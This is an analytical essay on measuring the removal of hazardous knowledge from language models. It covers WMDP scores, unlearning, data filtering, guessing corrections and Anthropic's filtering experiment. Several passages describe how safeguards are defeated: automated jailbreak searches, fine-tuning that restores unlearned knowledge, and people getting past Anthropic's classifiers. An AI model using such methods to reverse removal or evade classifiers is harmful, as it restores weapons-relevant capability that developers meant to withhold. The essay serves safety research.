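# Whether a small drop on a hazardous-knowledge test can hide a large change in dangerous capability

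## Removing hazardous knowledge and measuring what is left

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a small part of that text would help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Developers can try to remove this knowledge from a model or keep the model from learning it. They usually judge the result by how far the average score falls on a test of weapons-related questions, but the size of that fall can be hard to interpret. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared a model trained on filtered data with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered model 33.7%. The drop of 2.9 percentage points looks small, but blind guessing earns 25% on these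 questions, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing.

Neither calculation shows how much the change matters to an attacker. An average counts every question equally, but a weapons project does not need every answer. If the few lost answers include one that the project would stall without, a small drop in score is a large loss to the attacker. A model can also lose most of its score and still keep the knowledge the attacker lacked.

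### Unlearning and data filtering

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. One widely used method, RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, or activations, which later layers use to produce an answer. RMU trains the finished model a little further on two bodies of text. On hazardous text, the training pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them very large, so that the later layers can do little with them. On harmless text (Wikipedia articles, in this case) it penalises any departure from the activations of the original model. The training minimises the sum of the two penalties,

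L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where α sets how strongly the method protects the harmless material.

Li and colleagues tried removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its score on the virology questions within MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would produce. The method had removed ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. Such losses limit how much a developer will remove. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

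Data filtering acts earlier, removing chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Typically a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise hazardous text, scores every document, and the developer drops those above some threshold. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous material but also more harmless science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found in its experiments that dropping individual tokens (words or fragments of words) reduced unwanted capabilities as much as dropping whole documents did, and did less harm to wanted ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists expense, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the practical difficulties of filtering. "Removal" here covers both unlearning and filtering.

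### Why refusal is not enough

The main safeguard in most models is training to refuse harmful requests. This training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get round the training. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even if a jailbreak works. Li and colleagues compared the two cases using an automated search for text that would break a model's refusals. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original version of Yi-34B, a larger open model, but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps against the unlearned version. They ran it on only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

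The same researchers also found that fine-tuning an unlearned model, or training it further, on text about hacking restored its cybersecurity score. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can manage this risk, since it decides who may fine-tune the model and can repeat the unlearning afterwards. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, loses that control because anyone can download the model, alter it and run it unobserved.

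Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. They note that a developer can neither recall released weights nor watch how people use them, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Knowledge that the model never learned cannot be reactivated, because it is not in the weights. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) likewise report that fine-tuning can rapidly reverse unlearning, while filtering is more resistant.

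Without better safeguards, open-weight models might keep widening access to the dual-use capabilities of the leading models a few months after those models appear, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). At least one large developer has used data filtering. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

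Filtering makes hazardous knowledge harder to get from a model, but an attacker who has the missing text can still train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Deep Ignorance*, that filtered models they had trained from scratch could often use hazardous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering removes only the knowledge stored in the model itself, which is what the usual tests measure.

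### What WMDP contains

The most common of these tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 after spending more than $200,000 on it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, of which 1,273 are in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The first release was larger, and the Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* gives a total of 4,157.) To mark each question, a program takes the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability and compares it with the answer key.

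To write the questions, academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might assist an attacker at each stage of a project, and then what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself help attackers, WMDP uses proxies. Its questions cover knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts flagged the items they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues withheld those from the public set.

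WMDP tests knowledge close to what developers most want to remove, rather than that knowledge itself, in the expectation that models will gain or lose the two together. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, similarly argue that a low score on such tests is reassuring and a high one is highly ambiguous. How reassuring a low score is depends on how closely the tested knowledge tracks the dangerous knowledge. That link might hold in ordinary models but fail after removal, if the process removed the neighbouring facts and left the dangerous ones.

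The questions are also spread unevenly. In cybersecurity, 1,242 cover finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and 20 cover gathering information about a target. In chemistry, 127 test general knowledge and 19 test purification. If a model answered all 19 purification questions correctly before removal and could only guess at them afterward, its chemistry average would fall by about 3.5 points and its average over all of WMDP by about 0.4 points. The counts reflect how many questions the consultants wrote on each subject, not how much an attacker would need the answers.

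Ho and Berg add that many WMDP questions resemble items from a science quiz, and that by mid-2025 leading models had almost no room left to improve on the test. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. WMDP is therefore of little use for identifying the most capable of today's strongest models. It can still detect the removal of hazardous knowledge, one of its two intended uses, because a high starting score leaves plenty of room to fall.

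### Chance level and the guess-corrected score

A model that knew nothing would still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. A WMDP score means little until one subtracts this chance level. A guesser's score would also vary with luck. 95% of the time, it would fall between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% on the 1,273 biology questions, and between about 21% and 29% on the 408 chemistry questions.

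The guess-corrected score turns accuracy into an estimate of knowledge. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With a chance level c, its accuracy a will on average be

a = k + (1 − k) · c,

and solving for k gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions. Correcting for guessing gives (63.7 − 25) / 75, or 51.6%, equivalent to knowing 657 of the 1,273 answers and guessing the rest. After unlearning with RMU, it scored 31.2%, which corrects to 8.3%, or about 105 answers. The raw score roughly halved, while the estimate of knowledge fell by 84%. Li and colleagues describe the new score as near random, which is fair, though it is well above what luck would explain.

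Examiners of human students have used the same correction for about a century, usually as a penalty. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* describes a version that deducts 1/(n − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer on a question with n options. With four options the deduction is a third of a mark, which makes the calculation identical to the formula above.

Critics have objected to the correction for nearly as long. It assumes that test takers either know an answer or guess blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". As the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* explains, this leaves no room for partial knowledge. A model that could only rule out one wrong option on every question would score 33.3%, and the formula would credit it with knowing 11% of the answers when it knew none. Anthropic's unfiltered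 model scored almost the same, 33.7%, so the same low score can come from vague familiarity with everything or a firm grasp of a few things, which would be very different to an attacker. The guess-corrected score is still a better starting point than raw accuracy, provided one reads it as the number of known answers that would produce the result if the rest were blind guesses, and not as a count of facts in the model.

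### Uplift

All of these scores measure a model on its own, but the worry is about what people can do with it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, though organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it broadly for any gain in human performance, while uplift studies at the British government's AI safety institute concern harmful tasks in particular. OpenAI has occasionally used the term for changes between versions of a model, with no people involved.

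To measure uplift, researchers have to observe people working with and without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing the first group's performance by the second's:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people alone).

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet got about 5% of a set of computer-based biology problems right, and novices who also had language models got over 17%. The second score is about 12 percentage points higher and more than three times the first.

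A WMDP score cannot replace such a comparison, mainly because it has no second group. It measures whether the model has a piece of knowledge, but not whether the user could have found it without the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of WMDP's biology topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can easily find online. Removing that knowledge lowers the score but may delay an attacker by only a few minutes of searching.

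The user also has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it, perhaps with little practice and without a proper laboratory. Ho and Berg point out that written tests miss most of this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), LLM assistance did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed a laboratory workflow, even though the models the novices used did well on biology tests.

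But a test score can also understate how useful a model is. If a person could not have done the task alone, the denominator of the uplift ratio is zero, so a single success with the model makes the uplift infinite. The help that produced that success might correspond to one question in WMDP, or to none.

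## The argument, worked through with numbers

The case against relying on an average score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some pieces of knowledge are worth far more than others to someone building a weapon.
2. A project can fail for want of one piece.
3. An average score counts every question alike.
4. So the change in a model's average score can misstate the change in danger, in either direction.

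The third premise is true of any plain average. The other two are claims about weapons projects, and Li and colleagues relied on versions of both when they designed WMDP. They write that finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it is frequently the hardest part of a cyberattack and can take years. They also argue that because a cyberweapon needs several components, removing a model's knowledge of those components makes the model less hazardous. They thought the search for weaknesses so important that they wrote most of their cybersecurity questions about it. This roughly weights the average by the importance of each topic, but within a topic, a question about something decisive still counts the same as one about something trivial.

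The conclusion says only that the average *can* mislead. Whether it does in a particular case depends on which answers the model lost.

### Three meanings of the tail

People who worry about the last few percent of a score are often worried about the tail of a body of knowledge, the small part at its extreme. The tail can mean the hardest knowledge, which people and models most often get wrong, the rarest, which few documents contain, or the most hazardous, which would add most to the harm an attacker could do.

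The argument depends on decisive knowledge, which is knowledge that a project fails without and that its builders cannot easily get elsewhere. Losing the tail, in whichever sense, hurts an attacker only to the extent that the tail overlaps with decisive knowledge, and the two can fail to overlap in several ways.

Knowledge can be hard or rare without being decisive. Writing code to exploit a software weakness can take great skill, but Li and colleagues point out that much less skilled people can use the code once someone has packaged it in a ready-made tool. Much rare knowledge is trivia, and a person with a search engine can find a rare fact if it is on even one web page. The most hazardous knowledge is also not always the hardest. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the 122 sensitive biology questions that Li and colleagues kept private as on the public ones. A decisive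 fact may be easy to understand even if few people have written it down.

So a finding that removal takes the hardest or rarest answers first would not by itself show that it takes the decisive ones.

### Forty questions out of 1,273

Suppose that 40 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions test decisive knowledge, and that an attacker could look up or do without everything else. (The number is invented. WMDP does not label any question as decisive.) A model that knew all 40 answers forgets them and now guesses. It loses 40 correct answers and wins back about 10 by luck, so its score falls by 30/1,273, or 2.4 percentage points. In general, forgetting m answers out of n lowers the score by

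(1 − c) · m / n,

where c is the chance level. The attacker has lost everything decisive, and the developer sees a drop that looks negligible.

A model that has forgotten everything except those 40 answers gets them right, guesses at the other 1,233 and scores 27.4% on average. If it started at 63.7%, as Zephyr-7B did, its score has fallen by 36 points to just above chance. A developer might well report that removal had succeeded, although the model has kept all the decisive knowledge.

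The developer could not even be sure that this model knew anything. The standard error, which measures how much a blind guesser's score varies with luck, is

√(c(1 − c) / n) = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) ≈ 1.2 points.

A score of 27.4% is therefore 1.9 standard errors above chance. A blind guesser would do at least that well about one time in 40. The model that knows the 40 answers still guesses on the rest, so its score also varies with luck, and about half the time it would fall within the range that covers 95% of blind guessers. Rerunning the test would not help, because the model would normally choose the same answers.

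More questions would make a score slightly above chance easier to detect. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, studied the GPT-3 family of models on arithmetic problems that the smaller ones had seemed unable to do. When they generated more problems, every model scored above chance. A biology test four times as long, with the same share of decisive questions, would have a standard error of 0.6 points, and a score of 27.4% would then be almost four standard errors above chance.

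The small drop is also hard to detect. For a model that starts near 64%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points if we treat them as independent, so a fall of 2.4 points could easily be noise. Comparing the two models' answers question by question is more sensitive, since both take the same test. But even a perfect measurement of the fall would not identify the 40 lost answers. A developer who knew which 40 questions mattered could score them separately and see the result fall from 100% to about 25%, a drop too large to be noise.

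### Twenty steps

A small loss of knowledge can also compound across the steps of a project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, the model supplies what each step needs 95% of the time, and failures are independent. If any failure ends the project, it succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If removal lowers the model's success rate to 90% per step, that probability falls to 0.90²⁰, or 12%. The same loss of knowledge would lower the model's score on a four-option test by less than four points.

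Economists call this kind of process O-ring production. The name comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, and refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components. In Kremer's model a firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) · n · B,

where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that one can expect to survive that task. Within one chain of production, two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. Because the q's multiply, small differences in skill can produce very large differences in output, and Kremer uses this to explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries. He shows that the model is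 consistent with a range of economic facts, while granting that each may have other causes. That is some support for the idea that many kinds of work have this structure. It is no evidence that weapons projects do.

Kremer's definition of q also covers two situations that a defender would see very differently. A q of 0.95 may mean a 5% chance that the worker ruins the product, or a certainty that the product loses 5% of its value. With 20 tasks, the first meaning gives a 36% chance of a perfect product and a 64% chance of nothing. Under the second, every project yields something worth 36% of the full value, or 12% after removal. A firm that cares only about its average output would be indifferent between the two. But a crude weapon can still kill people, and where partial success is possible, the premise that one missing piece makes a project fail is too strong.

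The example changes considerably if the builder can look for answers elsewhere. Suppose the builder has an 80% chance of finding any answer the model lacks. Success per step is then 99% before removal and 98% after, and the project's chance of success falls only from 82% to 67%. The weakened model is still extremely useful, because a builder with no model, who found each answer 80% of the time, would complete all 20 steps about 1% of the time.

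This version assumes that every missing answer is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that the builder can always find 16 of the 20 answers and can never find the other four. The effect of removal then depends almost entirely on how many of those four are among the answers lost.

| Where the model's losses fall | Model's average success per step | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
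| No removal | 95% | 81% |
| Only on the 16 answers the builder can find | 90% | 81% |
| Evenly on all 20 | 90% | 66% |
| Only on the four answers the builder cannot find | 90% | 24% |

The average falls by five points in each of the last three rows, but the project's chances fall by anywhere from zero to 57 points.

### Linked failures and second attempts

These figures depend on steps failing independently, which Kremer also assumes. So do Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, when they work out how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that a model completes without error with probability s is about

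H = ln(s) / ln(p).

By that formula, a model has an even chance of finishing 13.5 steps if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and 6.6 steps at 90%. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and then show that real models depart from it. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up, so the models needed no outside knowledge and no plan of their own. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its runs right. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem.

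So errors can cluster. Sinha and colleagues studied slips rather than ignorance, but ignorance probably clusters too, because someone who understands a technique tends to understand most of the steps that use it. If it does, multiplying the probabilities for each step underestimates the builder's chance of success, because for a given average failure rate, concentrating failures in some projects leaves more projects with none. In the extreme case, a model knows either all 20 steps or none of them, and removal lowers the chance of success from 95% to 90%, instead of from 36% to 12%.

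Repeated attempts also reduce the ratio between the chances of success before and after removal. Kremer lets firms repeat the whole process as often as they like. A builder who makes five independent attempts at the 20-step project has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once before removal and a 48% chance after it. The ratio is less than two, compared with about three for a single attempt.

A builder who can check each step before starting the next does better still. In one variant of Kremer's model, workers catch mistakes between stages and waste no more work on a spoiled product. His example is Rembrandt, who would paint the face and hands only if an assistant's work on the figure was acceptable. If the builder can also repeat a failed step without starting the project over, finishing takes about 21 attempts at individual steps before removal and 22 after. Removal adds about 6% to the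 work.

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the others. That is reasonable for accidental slips, but a builder who lacks a fact will fail in the same way every time until they find it. Some mistakes also stay hidden until the end, and materials run out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices could attempt each laboratory task as often as they wished over eight weeks, but fewer than 7% of either group completed the core sequence.

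### All-or-nothing scoring

The same multiplication is behind a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo propose that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, it will earn credit about pᴸ of the time under scoring that accepts only perfect answers. As p rises smoothly with the size of the model, pᴸ stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. The tokens are not really independent, as the researchers concede, but the approximation resembles the published results. In their arithmetic experiments, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as models grew, but the improvement was gradual when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench,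 a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

The same reasoning in reverse supports the argument about removal, since a slight loss of knowledge everywhere could sharply reduce the ability to finish a long task. Schaeffer and his co-authors attribute the steepness to the measure, which is reasonable for a test because the researcher chooses how to mark it. But a weapons project may not allow partial success, and in that case the steep fall is real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises a related doubt about the original experiments. It questions whether counting wrong tokens is a suitable way to measure arithmetic, where a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

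Some jumps also seem to remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) shows three BIG-Bench tasks on which performance rose sharply even under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports jumps under continuous measures. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), it explains that an ability appears when a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a certain point. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested. If such thresholds exist, a model just past one might lose an ability after quite a small removal of knowledge. This is a guess, because these experiments compared models of different sizes or stages of training and did not remove knowledge from any of them.

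WMDP's marking is all-or-nothing too, since even a narrow lead for the correct option earns the full mark. Suppose removal cuts the probability of the correct option from 90% to 40% and leaves each wrong option at 20%. The score stays the same, although the model is much less sure of the answer. On another question, a fall from 26% to 24% might lose the model the whole mark. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that multiple-choice results depend on how probability moves among the wrong options as well as on the probability of the right one. A small drop in score can therefore reflect either a broad weakening of the model's knowledge or a few marginal changes of answer. A developer who recorded the probabilities could tell which had happened.

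### What a builder can get elsewhere

The 80% in the 20-step example stands for everything outside the model's stored knowledge, including search engines, textbooks, colleagues and other models. Much of the disagreement about removal is over how large that figure is. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of the company's models, measures a model's usefulness by comparing it with the internet.

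There is good reason to think the figure is high, since much of what a filter removes is published text that a patient reader can still find. On this view, the model mainly saves the builder time by picking out the relevant passages and explaining them. But an unskilled builder may lack both the time and the ability to pick out those passages. A fact in an obscure paper is hard to find for someone who does not know it exists.

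The figure may also be rising. *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, O'Brien, thought in 2025 that giving a filtered model a search tool would add little to the danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. He writes that he knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An agent that can search and reason well may replace its own missing knowledge. If it or its user could recover 95% of the missing answers, the project in the example would succeed 95% of the time before removal and 90% after.

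Knowledge also isn't decisive if something else already blocks the project. Ho and Berg note that sceptics about AI-assisted bioweapons stress physical obstacles. If the builder has no chance of completing one of the necessary steps, the probability of success is zero with either model, so removing the knowledge would change nothing. Li and colleagues respond that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken these obstacles, and that some knowledge helps a builder get around them. If it does, that knowledge may well be decisive.

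### Knowledge that was never in the model

Removal can take away only what a model has learned, and some of the hardest knowledge in a weapons project may never have been in the model's training text. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents, from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

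MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building the bomb. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, because a later programme could not simply copy the old designs and would have to reinvent part of the craft. The explicit requirements alone make a long list. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives an incomplete one that includes fissile material, several kinds of specialist and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

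If biological projects are similar, the hardest knowledge lies largely outside any language model, and removing the written part will change less than the 20-step example suggests. Suppose that five of the 20 steps depend on manual skill and that a novice succeeds at each of them half the time, whichever language model they use. Lowering the model's success rate on the other 15 steps from 95% to 90% reduces the chance of completing the project from 1.4% to 0.6%. The chance falls by more than half, but by less than one percentage point. In Kremer's model, too, better work on one task adds more to output when the other tasks go well. Removing the written knowledge would therefore lower the chance of success by more percentage points for a skilled team with one gap in its knowledge than for a beginner who is likely to fail anyway.

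Another case from the history of nuclear weapons, the Nth Country Experiment, points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified sources. They produced a design, which suggests that able people can make substantial progress using explicit knowledge. But they did not have to build a working device, so the experiment did not test the skills needed to make one.

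Some tacit knowledge can also be written down, and then a model can learn it and a developer can remove it from the model. Li and colleagues say that WMDP's biology questions cover some knowledge of this kind, such as how to work out why an experiment has failed. Such advice may be among the most valuable things a model can offer a novice with no expert to ask. The objection from tacit knowledge is weakest in cybersecurity. Finding a vulnerability may take years of practice, but the code that exploits it is text, which a model can learn to write.

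## Anthropic's filter: a fall from 33.7% to 30.8%

Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiment in August 2025 and concluded that filtering can make a model safer without making it less useful. Some months later, another Anthropic employee was much less hopeful about the method. The two views may still be compatible because of what the experiment measured.

### How the experiment worked

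The filter needed a classifier to score every training document for harmful content, in this case material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chen and colleagues compared six methods. The method that needed the least computation measured how densely hazardous terms from a list appeared in a document. Another compared two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one. The two most relevant here used language models to recognise content described in a written "constitution". One was a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model instructed through a prompt.

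The researchers had no labelled documents on which to test the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without safety training wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. They scored every classifier except the list of names by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful and R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. The prompted Sonnet came first with 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the small model did the scanning. The researchers tried it alone, together with the list of names, and with the prompted Sonnet as a second step.

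They then trained pairs of models from scratch, identical except that one model in each pair was trained on filtered data. The filtered set came from a larger initial pool, so that both models were trained on the same number of examples. WMDP questions measured harmful ability. Five tests measured harmless ability: MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code. Scores on the chemistry and biology questions were most at risk, because a filter that removes too much removes ordinary science first.

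The small model worked best alone. When it removed every document scoring above 0.939, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%, and none of the harmless scores fell significantly. (Mathematics was noisy, improving at some thresholds and getting worse at others.)

The filter stopped working when the prompted Sonnet was added. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. Sonnet had been the best classifier on the synthetic documents, but that result did not predict how well it would filter real training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt.

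The researchers also used WMDP in both stages. They used its questions to produce the harmful documents for comparing classifiers, and its scores to help choose among filters and thresholds. The chosen filter may therefore work better on WMDP than on hazardous knowledge in general, and the reported drop may slightly overstate its effect.

### One result, three descriptions

The same pair of scores supports three descriptions of what the filter did.

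| Measure | Unfiltered | Filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.7% | 30.8% | down 2.9 points |
| Margin above chance | 8.7 points | 5.8 points | down 33% |
| Guess-corrected score | 11.6% | 7.7% | down 3.9 points |

Chen and colleagues lead with the 33% figure. The guess-corrected score also falls by a third, because correcting for guessing divides both margins above chance by the same 75 points. All three descriptions are accurate, but readers could form quite different ideas of how well the filter worked depending on which one they saw.

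The 33% is also less certain than the accuracies, since it is a ratio of two small margins, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the share of the margin that survives filtering has an error of

(5.8 / 8.7) × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055,

so the reduction is 33% give or take 5.5 points. If the reported ±0.4 is a standard error, the 95% range for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. If it is already a 95% interval, the range is about 28% to 39%. The filter clearly did something in either case. Even on the first reading, a drop of 2.9 points is about five standard errors from zero.

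However, the ±0.4 looks too small to include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be on the test. WMDP has 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, and a score near 34% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.15 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 would take roughly 14,000 questions. The reported error more likely reflects variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If so, rerunning the test should give much the same result, but a different set of questions about weapons could show a reduction of a third, a tenth or a half.

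### A model that knew little to begin with

A guess-corrected score of 11.6% on 1,681 questions is equivalent to knowing about 195 answers and guessing the rest. After filtering, the number of known answers falls to about 130. On this reading, the unfiltered model was already guessing on nearly 1,500 questions, and no filter can lower a model's score on questions it already couldn't answer. If the filter removed the only documents that explained some difficult and important technique, the loss would probably not have shown up in the experiment.

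Human experts score about 60% on WMDP, or 47% after correcting for guessing, and the unfiltered model had about a quarter of that corrected score. The experiment therefore compared a model with little hazardous knowledge to one with even less. Training a matched pair from scratch is the right way to test whether filtering has any effect, but this experiment can't show whether filtering takes expertise away from a model that would otherwise have had it.

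The score left after filtering depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, scored about 87%, or 83% after correction. If filtering had removed a third of the corrected score, o1's uncorrected score would still have been about 66%, above the human experts. There is no particular reason to expect the proportion to stay at a third. A larger model may pick up a fact from fewer mentions, which would make filtering less effective, or it may lose more because it would otherwise have learned more.

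The reassuring results on harmless science may have the same weakness. A model this weak on WMDP probably knew little advanced biology of any kind, so a filter that removed advanced biology might not have visibly harmed it. The harm could be greater in a model that scientists would want to use.

### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had not adopted filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering could in principle protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights. But he wrote that filtering out only information directly related to such weapons had "relatively small effects on AI capabilities in these domains", and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and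 chemistry, and he was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify the loss to science. He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to filter for that too, but did not get enough assurance against misuse.

Anthropic relies mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor users' requests and the main model's answers and block harmful ones. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public test of an earlier version on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a more efficient version but acknowledges that no system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

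O'Brien, who had led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to settle anything. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a filter with several stages, and whether it had run the experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones. He wanted to know how the loss of dangerous ability compared with that of related harmless knowledge, and whether Anthropic had tried to restore the harmless knowledge. In his own work, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the tests used textbook-style questions, as WMDP does, or practical tasks that experts had designed for AI agents.

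O'Brien also did not accept that filtering must greatly hinder science. Few users need advanced virology, so a company could give nearly everyone a filtered model, train a copy further on the removed material, and offer that copy only to registered scientists. This seems a good solution for a company that controls access to its models, though it would have to vet the scientists and keep the second model from being stolen.

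His question about the tests matters most, because "small effects" could mean small on a test or small in practice, and the two have almost opposite implications. WMDP's public questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous knowledge, so a narrow filter that removed all the weapons-related text and none of the neighbouring science should barely change a WMDP score. If Anthropic used a test of that kind, the small effects are not evidence that narrow filtering fails.

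If Anthropic instead measured how far people or AI agents could get with realistic tasks, a small effect from the filter would be a serious objection to it. It would mean that the removed text had contributed little to those tasks, or that the models had found a way to do without it.

Wei did not say which he meant. His remark about assurance suggests he had a practical standard in mind, since a company that has to guarantee a model is safe needs more than a sign that filtering helps. He might even have been thinking of results like those of Chen and colleagues, as most people would call a drop of 2.9 points small even though it is a third of the margin above chance. His point about tools holds on either reading if a model can find the missing knowledge by searching.

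### Claude Opus 4

A commenter on Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN material from the training data of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to the commenter, Anthropic wanted to keep the model below AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the threshold at which it requires stronger safeguards, but the model did not end up conclusively below it. For CBRN weapons, a model crosses that threshold when it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use them.

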